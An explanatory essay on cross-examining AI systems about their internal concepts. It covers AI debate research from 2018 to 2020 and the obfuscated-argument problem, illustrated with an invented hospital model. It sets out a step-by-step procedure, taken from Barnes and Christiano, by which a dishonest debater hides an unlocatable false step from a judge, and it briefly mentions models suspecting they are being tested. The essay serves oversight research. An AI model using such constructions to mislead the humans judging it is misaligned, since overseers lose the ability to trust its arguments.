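# Obfuscated arguments and the limits of cross-examining an AI about its concepts

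## What it means to cross-examine an AI about its concepts

Cross-examining an AI about its concepts means asking it what some part of its internals represents and then questioning the answer, usually with the help of a second AI that is rewarded for finding faults. The practice is part of AI safety research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. It draws on debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a weaker judge decides who wins. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which reaches a false conclusion through an error that neither side can efficiently locate. Those debates used physics questions, for which somebody knows the right answer, but no textbook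 covers the concepts that an AI has formed for itself.

### Internal variables and their translations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a programmer, determines these steps by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs are right. Along the way, the network comes to compute intermediate results that help with the task. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a language model such as Claude turns words into long lists of numbers, then turns the numbers back into words at the end. Researchers call the numbers in the middle activations.

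Some of these numbers, or weighted sums of them, consistently track a feature of the input. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weighted sum that becomes large on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", which could fittingly be described as "city names". Any such quantity is an internal variable. The network computes it and may use it in later steps, but no programmer named it.

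A concept translation is a statement in human terms of what an internal variable stands for, such as "city names" in a very simple case. Often no single variable matches a human concept, so the translation has to be a small calculation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A person treats the diamond's location as one variable, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The AI may instead have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. The translation then has to search those points for the diamond and work out which of the human values matches its position.

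Either way, the translation is a claim that can sound right and still be false. In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found that parts of its brain predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the very large number of comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that the tools for reading networks have the same weakness, since several of them produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a stated alternative.

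### The hospital model, an invented example

In an invented example, a hospital's model uses monitor traces, laboratory values and everything the staff enter to predict which patients will need intensive care within a day. Researchers find an internal variable V that is high for some patients and low for the rest, and they consider two accounts of what it means. On the patient account, V means "the patient is deteriorating". On the chart account, V means "staff have recorded that the patient is deteriorating", where a record may be a note, a changed code or an order for hourly readings. Staff never record a deterioration that is not happening, but they do miss some.

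| Invented case | V on the patient account | V on the chart account |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating, and staff recorded it | high | high |
| Stable, and staff recorded nothing | low | low |
| Deteriorating, and staff recorded nothing | high | low |

The two accounts differ only in the last row, and the hospital has the fewest examples of that row because it learns who was deteriorating mostly from its own charts. A researcher could check V against ten thousand charted cases and find that both accounts fit all of them. The hospital would discover some missed patients later, through a death or a sudden transfer, but only a small number.

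If the chart account is true, a hospital that uses V as an alarm will get no warning about exactly the patients nobody is watching. Christiano and colleagues built their central problem on the same pattern. In their problem, two ways of answering questions about the vault give the same answers in every case a person can label, but different answers when the person has missed something.

### Why ask the AI at all

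The obvious alternative to cross-examining a network is to read it directly, but its size makes this hard. Li and colleagues worked with a published catalogue for Llama-3.1-8B that lists about 131,000 candidate features after each layer, and leading models are far larger. Some of the teams best placed to do the reading have also turned to other work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand how networks work to research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less of it.

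Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is more optimistic about how readable networks are. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that only about 2 to 4 percent of its neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) still lack an explanation, and offers this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, there will be far more concept translations, but that would not settle which of two close translations is right, as one of Cammarata's own cases shows. An automatic tool had attributed several unrelated functions to a neuron for the Titanic. Often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

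There is also some evidence that a model is good at describing its own internals. Li and colleagues trained several language models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their descriptions with reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, compared with 40 without the special training. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 70 after training. The gap between the two trained models was wider on raw activations of a kind not included in the training. The correlation between real activity and activity predicted from a description was 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.21 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B, from the same family, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model.

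However, the result is less reassuring for V than it seems. The reference descriptions came from an automatic procedure that identifies which inputs make a feature active. If nearly all the hospital's inputs are cases in which staff noticed the deterioration, "deteriorating patients" and "patients whom staff have recorded as deteriorating" describe those inputs equally well. A model trained on such descriptions would learn to give one of the two, and nobody could tell from the training whether it was the right one.

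The strongest reason to ask an AI is that it may offer an explanation no person would have thought of. Anthropic trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A description counts as good when the reconstruction is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and that the descriptions suggested the model was fixated on the idea that the user was a native speaker of that language. This hint led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They could confirm the fault by reading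 those pairs, whereas without the hint they would have had to search an enormous body of text without knowing what to look for.

### Checking and finding

The Opus case worked because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One adviser proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali because it is warmer. The first objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person could not have compared every destination in the world, but at each step has only one small point to check, such as how long a passport takes. Stopping early would also have been a mistake, since Bali looked like the obvious choice before the passport objection and seemed ruled out just after it.

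The hope behind cross-examination is that a person who cannot produce an account of V, or verify a whole one, might still be able to check the single point a capable critic picks out.

In debate, the judge is a human, or a weaker model standing in for one, who decides the outcome and can directly check only small claims. The honest debater defends a true answer and the dishonest debater defends a false one, but the judge does not know which debater is honest. In training, the two debaters would normally be copies of the same model, so that neither is more capable than the other.

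They argue over a tree of claims. The answer is at the top and rests on a few subclaims. Each subclaim rests on further subclaims, down to the leaves, which are claims small enough for the judge to check. The argument fails if a leaf is false or if a claim higher up does not follow from the ones beneath it.

In the invented hospital, a debater who defends the patient account might split it into three subclaims: V rises before staff record anything, V stays high when one deletes the notes from the input, and staff concern doesn't affect V by any other route. The third subclaim is large and splits further by ward and by type of entry, since concern can show in an order for hourly readings as well as in a note. A leaf far down the tree might be "for this patient V was high at 02:10, and the first nursing note came at 02:45". A judge with access to the logs can check that in a minute.

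The debaters follow only one path through the argument tree. Beth Barnes, who ran the 2020 experiments with Christiano, explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that one debater has the tree in its head and the other goes down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the path ends at a sound leaf, the judge has learned something about the entire tree, because a capable opponent would have gone to a flawed leaf if there were one. Checking only one path matters because, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of a computation that a human can judge may be too long for even the AI to write out, while the version that another AI can judge is quite short.

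All of this depends on the opponent's skill. A sound leaf at the end of the path is good evidence only if the opponent could have found an unsound leaf if there were any.

### An error nobody can find, and a claim nobody can judge

Suppose the chart account is the true one in the invented hospital, and the dishonest debater defends the patient account with a tree of 5,000 leaves, three of which are false. The honest debater has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but doesn't know which leaves are false. Checking fifty leaves at random gives about a 3 percent chance of finding a false one. So the honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's argument. In this kind of failure, the judge could recognise the error at once if someone pointed to it, but neither debater can locate it.

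Questioning can also fail after the debaters have found the decisive point. Suppose that V rose at 02:10, and that a nurse had ordered hourly readings at 02:05. The honest debater says that V rose because of the order, and the dishonest debater says that it rose because of the heart-rate trace. Both times are in the log, but the log does not show which of the two the network used, and the judge cannot read the network. Speaking to Filan, Barnes compared the judge's position to listening to two physicists disagree about a problem that the listener does not understand at all, each saying that the other has made a mistake. The listener cannot tell whom to believe by paying close attention to what they say.

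Anthropic's method for putting activations into words has a similar limit. Its descriptions sometimes include invented details. For example, one attributed a phrase about a white jacket to a text that didn't contain it. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but no one can directly check a description of what the model believed, because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it, the underlying beliefs are unobservable. They therefore tested indirectly whether the descriptions pick up a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They made the test scenarios more realistic and found that signs of suspicion became rarer, as expected.

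The two failures call for different remedies. When nobody can find the error, it helps to search in a better way, use a smaller argument, or use one that still holds despite a few mistakes. None of these helps a judge who is already looking at the right claim but can't tell whether it is true. That judge needs new evidence, such as a second run of the hospital model with the nurse's order deleted, or more knowledge of how the model works. A real dispute over V could easily involve both failures, with a long argument whose flaw is hard to find and whose leaves are hard to judge.

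Suppose a person at the hypothetical hospital asks the AI what V means and gets an explanation they could never have worked out alone. A second, equally capable AI questions that explanation at length and exposes no flaw. What is the person now justified in believing about V?

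## Debate and cross-examination, 2018 to 2020

A person can learn something from a second AI's failure to find a flaw only if flaws are easier to expose than to hide. The central claim of Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal was that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They did not try to prove this for human judges. They believed experiments would be needed to show whether it holds in a given setting, and over the next two years researchers found several settings in which it did not hold.

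### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, each debater states an answer, then the two take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks whichever debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but the two systems could then settle on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded.

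The debaters learn by self-play. A model repeatedly argues against a copy of itself, and training strengthens whatever tends to win. Self-play had already produced AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, and Irving and colleagues treat a game of Go as a debate about the best move. A novice who cannot judge one of AlphaZero's moves by looking at it can have two copies of AlphaZero play out the rest of the game, then count the score.

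The debaters choose their own answers during training, and may choose the same one. The hope is that by the end of training both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The system can then answer questions without a debate. A person who asks it about V might therefore never see an argument, and would be relying on true answers having won the debates during training.

### A debate about prime numbers

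Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many prime numbers there are up to 20. Alice answers nine, but Bob knows there are eight. The judge can add small numbers and test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count the primes in the whole range.

Alice has to split her answer, so she claims five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second figure is right, so Bob challenges the first. Alice splits again, into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the range from 6 to 10, where 7 is the only prime. Alice now claims one prime from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10, and Bob challenges the second claim. She has to say whether 9 or 10 is the prime, and she picks 9. The judge notices that 9 is 3 times 3, and Alice loses.

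Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but at every step it had to be in one half or the other. If she had answered eight at the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge. Halving also keeps the debate short, since a range of about a billion numbers takes only thirty rounds.

However, Bob must know at every step which half contains the lie. This is easy for the first twenty numbers, but for numbers hundreds of digits long, he would have to count the primes in ranges too large for any computer to search one number at a time.

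### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues used this kind of example to connect debate with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. Adding turns to the debate then enlarges the class of questions the same judge can settle.

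| What the judge hears | Condition for the answer "yes" to question q | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) | P |
| One statement | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Here ∃ means that Alice has some statement available, and ∀ means that her case survives any reply from Bob. In a debate with one statement, Alice supplies a solution and the judge checks it. With many turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. This class includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters always make the best possible move, so the proof gives them unlimited computing power.

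Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, later showed that the judge has to read very little. In their construction, where the debaters are again all-powerful, Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a circuit, and Bob points to one gate whose output he thinks is wrong. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob chose and 3 more to check it. They call this cross-examination, but it differs from the procedure the 2020 rules introduced under that name.

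Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also saw that halving fails when a process involves chance. If Alice describes a noisy simulation, she can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Bob then has no single wrong step to point to.

Irving and colleagues also worried about judges who do not know the terms used in a debate. They imagined a dispute in advanced mathematics that had narrowed to a few lines about "functors" and "adjoints". A judge who has never met these words may still see that the last line follows from the earlier ones. They expected that this would leave readers uneasy, and thought it harder still to debate concepts that people use but cannot formalise. "Deteriorating" may well be such a concept, apart from the question of how V represents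 it.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits instead of language. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-blank pixels. Two players saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one non-blank pixel at a time to the judge. They could choose whichever pixels helped their case, but could not lie about them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

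A search program played both sides, rather than trained models. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations against the actual judge. The liar played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and won the image if it won any of those games. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar uncommitted | Honest player wins, liar committed |
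|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in both versions, but much more when the liar had to commit to one digit. A liar who had not committed could change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed. The liar did best when claiming that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only non-blank pixels, which prevented the honest player from showing a gap where an 8 would have had ink.

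The experiment supports the idea that an honest player can usually find better evidence than a liar. It supports this less strongly for arguments in words, where a debater can misstate the evidence. Irving and colleagues tested such arguments only in an informal game, in which people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog and each could reveal one pixel. A liar who called the cat's green eye a blade of grass soon had to explain why there was no green just above or below it. Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game.

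### When truth-telling wins

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned the pixel game into a mathematical model. In their "feature debates", the world is a long list of facts, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing facts, always truthfully, and each can reveal N. The judge updates correctly on every fact but doesn't account for how the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Each debater is rewarded for giving an answer that is closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is.

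In this model, truth-telling wins if the answer depends on no more than N facts, because an honest debater can then reveal them all. If the answer depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Debate can fail when the answer to a question is yes only if many facts all hold. In the invented hospital, suppose that the patient account is true, but establishing it means ruling out thirty separate routes by which staff concern might affect V. Each debater can present only ten findings. The honest debater rules out ten routes, and the dishonest one talks about something else. A judge who gives each of the remaining twenty routes an even chance of being open will put the probability that all are closed at about one in a million.

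A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe a true fact so unlikely that the judge had ignored it. It would rule out the true answer if not for a second, equally unlikely fact, which is also true. When the dishonest debater reveals the first fact, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the second. In a harsher version, it takes many facts to explain away a single one. If the turns run out before the honest debater has revealed them all, the judge is left with a misleading first impression.

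In other cases the judge's opinion swings back and forth with each new fact, so whoever speaks last wins. An easy way to test for this in a real debate is to run it again with the order reversed. If the outcome changes much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence for or against an answer, because their weights add up. Each side plays its strongest evidence, the order makes no difference, and the debate can stop as soon as the losing side cannot catch up.

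The model leaves out the commitments that made the debate about primes so short. Alice committed to "five primes up to 10", and Bob could hold her to it without checking each number. Kovařík and Carey regard such commitments as critical to the success of debate. However, holding a debater to what a statement meant is harder in natural language.

### Physics debates between people

A team at OpenAI had people play the debaters to find out how debate works in ordinary language. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019, and Barnes and Christiano later extended the account to the end of 2020. The team reasoned that a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson has a reason to give lazy and wrong answers. Rules that gave the physicist a reason to answer honestly might do the same for an AI.

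The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that the debaters understood deeply and that careful judges still got wrong. A question about slinky springs caused trouble because videos clearly showed what the springs do, but nobody on the team could explain why.

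The debaters, who included team members and paid contractors, knew more physics than the judges. The first judges were online workers, many of whom rushed. The method was still unreliable with better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. For the later debates, Barnes and Christiano screened online workers with a short test. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be careful but would not already know the answer. Another person, who knew no more physics than a judge and did not see the debate, settled what the wording of a problem meant.

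The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. Early on, it stopped making statistical comparisons and began changing the rules whenever a debate went wrong. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. It is therefore good evidence about how people cheat at debate, but it gives no success rate for the revised rules.

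### Repairs to the rules

In the early debates, people wrote freely, and the dishonest debater avoided awkward questions. In one exchange about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which points the debaters had answered, so Barnes and colleagues introduced rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims within 250 characters. They wrote at the same time, which made it harder for a dishonest debater to set the terms of the discussion. Each then objected to parts of the other's argument, and a debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate on the last and narrowest round.

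In the new format, a debater could mislead with claims that were all true. In the hospital example, "V was high in ten thousand charted cases of deterioration" is true but wrongly suggests that V would also be high in uncharted cases. An opponent who has to attack a particular claim has no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by including in every round the question of which overall answer was better, given the answers in that round. The honest debater could then choose to argue about that question. They also had the debaters argue over which of two answers was better rather than whether a claim was true, since a claim like "the King of France is bald" is not clearly true or false.

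The next problem was looping. If chance decides which debater chooses the next topic, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can settle. The team's solution was to deduct a few points from a debater for choosing. A debater who knows where the error is can give up points several times and win them back on reaching it, while one who has no error to find only loses points. The debate ends when neither is willing to give up points. Barnes told Filan that the deduction also discourages playing for a draw, which worried the team as much as a dishonest win because a method that usually ends in draws is useless.

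Scoring also had to change, because honest debaters are often unsure. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 98 percent chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99 percent. If the honest estimate is accurate, the dishonest debater looks better 98 times in 100, so counting wins rewards overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 points less.

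A new rule also let each answer depend on earlier ones. An honest debater may know that claims A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a probability of 50 percent hides that knowledge. Under the new rule, the debater can say that A is 50 percent likely and that B is impossible if A is true.

### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination was the rule meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. A dishonest debater can make a claim X that has two meanings, and argue that X is true and that X implies the answer. X is true under only one meaning and implies the answer only under the other. When the opponent challenges either step, the debater picks the meaning that defends it.

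This happened in the iceberg debates, where one debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the total displacement need not, so nothing has to spill. If it includes the air, it is wrong to say that it all sinks lower, because the air escapes. The honest debater could try to explain this to the judge, but the character limit was so tight that the explanation often failed.

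With an AI debater, one remedy is to save a copy of it whenever it makes a statement, which is impossible with a person. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about what happened after the statement. Barnes and colleagues allowed 200 characters for a question and 200 for the answer. The opponent could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happened out of the judge's sight, so it used none of the judge's time.

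The copy cannot predict which meaning will help the debater. If it always gives the same meaning, the debater is effectively committed to it, and the opponent can attack the step that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent can show two different ones side by side. Because both debaters are copies of one model and could share their internal activations, the opponent should be able to predict the answer and decide in advance which step to attack. If the copy evades the question, the opponent can rephrase it a few times and then quote the evasions.

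Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to list in advance every claim they might need, which is impossible when the argument could branch in so many ways. Her colleague Chelsea Voss suggested instead questioning a saved earlier copy of the debater, which lacks the later knowledge. This gives nearly the same result as the list without anyone having to write it.

Human debaters needed a substitute, and one option was backtracking. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debate returned to the original statement and continued from there with the meaning now fixed. This required good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back indefinitely. The other option was to use teams. In the version that Barnes and Christiano describe, a teammate reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers the question in the debater's place, which gives debaters a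 reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

### The claimed extension to NEXP

The saved copy also appeared, in theory, to let debate settle more questions. Alice's halving worked because each of her claims was short. If the dispute is about a very long computation, she has to describe the computer's entire memory at the halfway point, which may be far more than the judge can read. A shorter description would fit many exact states. Some of these states follow from the starting point and others lead to her false result, but none does both, so Bob cannot tell which half to challenge.

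Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for one digit of the memory at one time. The copy does not know why he is asking. If it is consistent, its answers are like entries in a huge table that Alice fixed in advance, and Bob can search the table for two consecutive moments where the later memory does not follow from the earlier. The judge sees only the few digits involved in that step, and if Alice changes one of them, Bob can quote the copy's answer.

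On this basis, Barnes and colleagues claimed that debate with cross-examination can settle any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP contains all of PSPACE. The argument assumes that Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer and, again, that both debaters have unlimited computing power. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought the hope they had based on unlimited computing power was overly optimistic.

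Barnes and colleagues also had doubts about training. A debater would do better if its opponent, a copy of itself, could not predict its answers, but its own saved copies would need to agree with each other. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. They thought this game has no equilibrium, so training might never converge.

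### "Deteriorating" under cross-examination

Suppose that the chart account is true in the invented hospital, so V is high only when staff have recorded a deterioration. The dishonest debater, defending the patient account, first claims that V is high whenever a patient in the records is deteriorating. The debater then concludes that V will warn the hospital about deteriorating patients whom nobody has noticed.

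The word "deteriorating" changes meaning between the steps. If the honest debater challenges the first step, the dishonest debater says the word meant patients whose charts record a deterioration, and produces ten thousand matching cases. If the honest debater challenges the second step, the dishonest debater uses the word to mean that the patient's body is failing, and it seems obvious that a signal for this would give a warning.

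So the honest debater questions the copy saved just after the first step: "A patient's blood pressure is falling and nobody has entered anything. Does your first claim cover this patient?" If the copy answers yes, the honest debater challenges the first step by citing one of the few missed patients the hospital later discovered, whose V was low in the log. If the copy answers no, the first step concerns only charted patients, and the warning about unnoticed patients does not follow. If the copy answers inconsistently, the judge sees both answers.

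The question works because the honest debater already has words for the two meanings and the judge can understand the difference. But it catches only a debater who shifts between the two meanings. A dishonest debater who always means the patient's body, and whose argument has three false leaves somewhere among 5,000, can give the same answer every time they are asked what "deteriorating" means.

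## The 2020 finding: wrong arguments whose error cannot be located

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could build a long argument with a hidden false step for every physics question the team had been studying. Irving and others had warned several years earlier that the best move in a debate might take more computing power than a debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation in ordinary language, and that the result is hard to tell from honest argument. They had found fixes for the other problems in their debates, but not for this one.

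### Two arguments that look the same to a judge

In an obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, a few flawed steps make the whole argument invalid. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are, and the argument is so large that any simple search is unlikely to find one. The honest debater's best reply is that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

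This matters more because honest arguments can produce the same exchange. Suppose both debaters know the conclusion is right, but the argument for it is long and fails if any step is wrong. The dishonest debater can reply that there must be a flaw somewhere and that nobody could be expected to find it.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | false | true |
| False steps | a few among very many | none |
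| The opponent's reply | "There is a flaw, but I can't find it" | "There is a flaw, but I can't find it" |
| A step the judge checks | almost always correct | always correct |

The judge could still tell the two cases apart if it were clear that a flaw would have been easy to find. So Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent could have shown a flaw if there were one. The claim may be false, the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from an intuition formed by seeing many examples, which the debater can't pass on in a debate.

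A judge cannot recognise an obfuscated argument by its artificiality, because honest debaters also have to argue for conclusions by routes they did not take to reach them. A physicist may reach an answer through a shortcut that feels right, and must then either justify the shortcut to a layperson or lay out the long version without it. The judge cannot rely on length either, because the long version of a correct argument can be just as complicated and depend on just as many claims all being true.

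### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano describe a procedure that a debater can follow without knowing whether the answer is true:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim is substantial enough to support your answer if the judge accepts it, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
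4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer. Then defend each of these two statements in the same way.

The error is hard to locate mainly because of the even chance in the second step. If a wrong answer guaranteed that the subclaim was false, the honest debater would attack the subclaim, and if it guaranteed that the subclaim was true, the honest debater would attack the step from the subclaim to the answer. At even odds, the honest debater knows that one of the two must fail but has no reason to attack one rather than the other.

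After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false statements that the judge is letting them assume. With that many false assumptions, the debater can easily defend almost anything.

In the invented hospital, suppose the chart account is true and the dishonest debater defends the patient account. The debater could use the subclaim "V does not depend on which blood tests the staff chose to order". This would probably be true if V tracked the patient's body. If V tracks what staff have recorded, the subclaim could be true or false, because V might pick up concern only from notes, codes and orders for hourly readings, or also from the choice of blood tests. The dishonest debater argues that the subclaim is true, and that a variable independent of the staff in this way must be tracking the patient. One of these two claims is wrong, but the honest debater,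 even if certain that V follows the charts, cannot say which without working out every effect that the choice of blood tests has on V.

### A tree with exactly one false leaf

Barnes and Christiano also carry out the procedure in formal logic, which shows exactly where the error goes. The statement A ⇒ F means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false.

Let F be the false claim that the debater has to defend. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and argues for two subclaims:

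- A
- A ⇒ F

A and A ⇒ F together imply F, which is false, so they cannot both be true. They cannot both be false either, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Exactly one of them is therefore false, and it is equally likely to be either.

To defend A, the debater picks another statement B, also with an even chance of being true, and argues for B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, the debater picks a statement C and does the same. The tree now has four leaves:

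| A | B | C | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | false | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | false |
| false | true | either | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | false | true | true |

Every row contains one false leaf. If A, B and C are independent, each row has a one-in-four probability, so each leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

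The subclaims are more complicated in this second round because A might be true, and a true statement must not produce false leaves, which would multiply the errors and make them easier to find. If the debater defended A with "B" and "B ⇒ A", a true A and a false B would add an unnecessary false leaf to the tree. When B ⇒ A replaces B in both subclaims, a true statement always splits into two true ones, and a false statement always splits into one true and one false.

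The debater can keep splitting as long as there are new statements to use. Each round doubles the number of leaves, and exactly one of them is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

Bob won the debate about prime numbers because he knew at every step which half contained the lie. Here, he needs to know whether A is true to choose between the two halves of the tree. He then needs to know about C if A is true, or B if A is false. Reaching the false leaf takes ten correct answers in a row, all to questions that the dishonest debater picked because neither side could answer them. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of reaching it is 1 in 1,024, the same as if he picked a leaf at random.

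An honest debater could defend a true claim with the same method, and all 1,024 leaves would be true. The judge would see two trees of the same shape that differ in a single leaf.

The argument is also obfuscated only because the questions at the forks are hard. If somebody could settle A, B, C and the rest with modest effort, ten answers would be enough to find the error. The construction therefore depends on whether a dishonest debater can keep finding hard questions.

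### How many leaves a judge would have to check

Suppose the judge stops relying on the debaters and checks leaves at random. If one of 1,024 leaves is false, the judge has a 20/1,024 chance, or about 2 percent, of finding it by checking 20 different leaves. To have a 95 percent chance, the judge has to check 973.

Finding sound leaves is also very weak evidence that the tree has no false ones. If a judge initially thinks the tree is equally likely to have one false leaf or none, and then finds that 20 leaves are sound, the judge should still put the probability of a false leaf at 49.5 percent.

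A judge could check every leaf of a tree this small. At a minute per leaf, 973 checks take about 16 hours, which might be worth it for a hospital alarm. But the dishonest debater can add ten more rounds of splitting with very little effort. That gives about a million leaves, which would take a judge almost two years to read without a break.

These figures also assume that the judge never makes a mistake. A judge who wrongly rejects one true leaf in a hundred would reject about ten in a tree of 1,024 whether or not the tree contained a false leaf, so the rejections would be very weak evidence that it did.

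An argument that can survive a few errors needs far fewer checks. If it fails only when at least a tenth of its leaves are false, each random check of a failed argument has at least a 10 percent chance of hitting a false leaf. The chance that 29 checks all miss is at most 0.9²⁹, a little under 5 percent. So 29 checks are enough for 95 percent confidence, even if the tree has a billion leaves.

| Argument | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a false leaf |
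|---|---|
| 1,024 leaves, fails if one is false | 973 |
| 1,048,576 leaves, fails if one is false | 996,148 |
| Any number of leaves, fails only if a tenth are false | 29 |

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough or robust enough that a random search would expose its flaws. They saw little point in an elaborate debate if there were enough resources to check most of the steps. The debaters could instead write out both arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them line by line.

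In the invented hospital, a robust argument for the patient account would be a list of a thousand deteriorating patients who all had a high V in the log and about whom staff had recorded nothing. The conclusion would still hold if fifty entries were wrong, and a judge could test the list in half an hour. But the hospital has found only a few such patients, so a debater has to make a conjunctive argument instead, ruling out every route by which staff concern could reach V.

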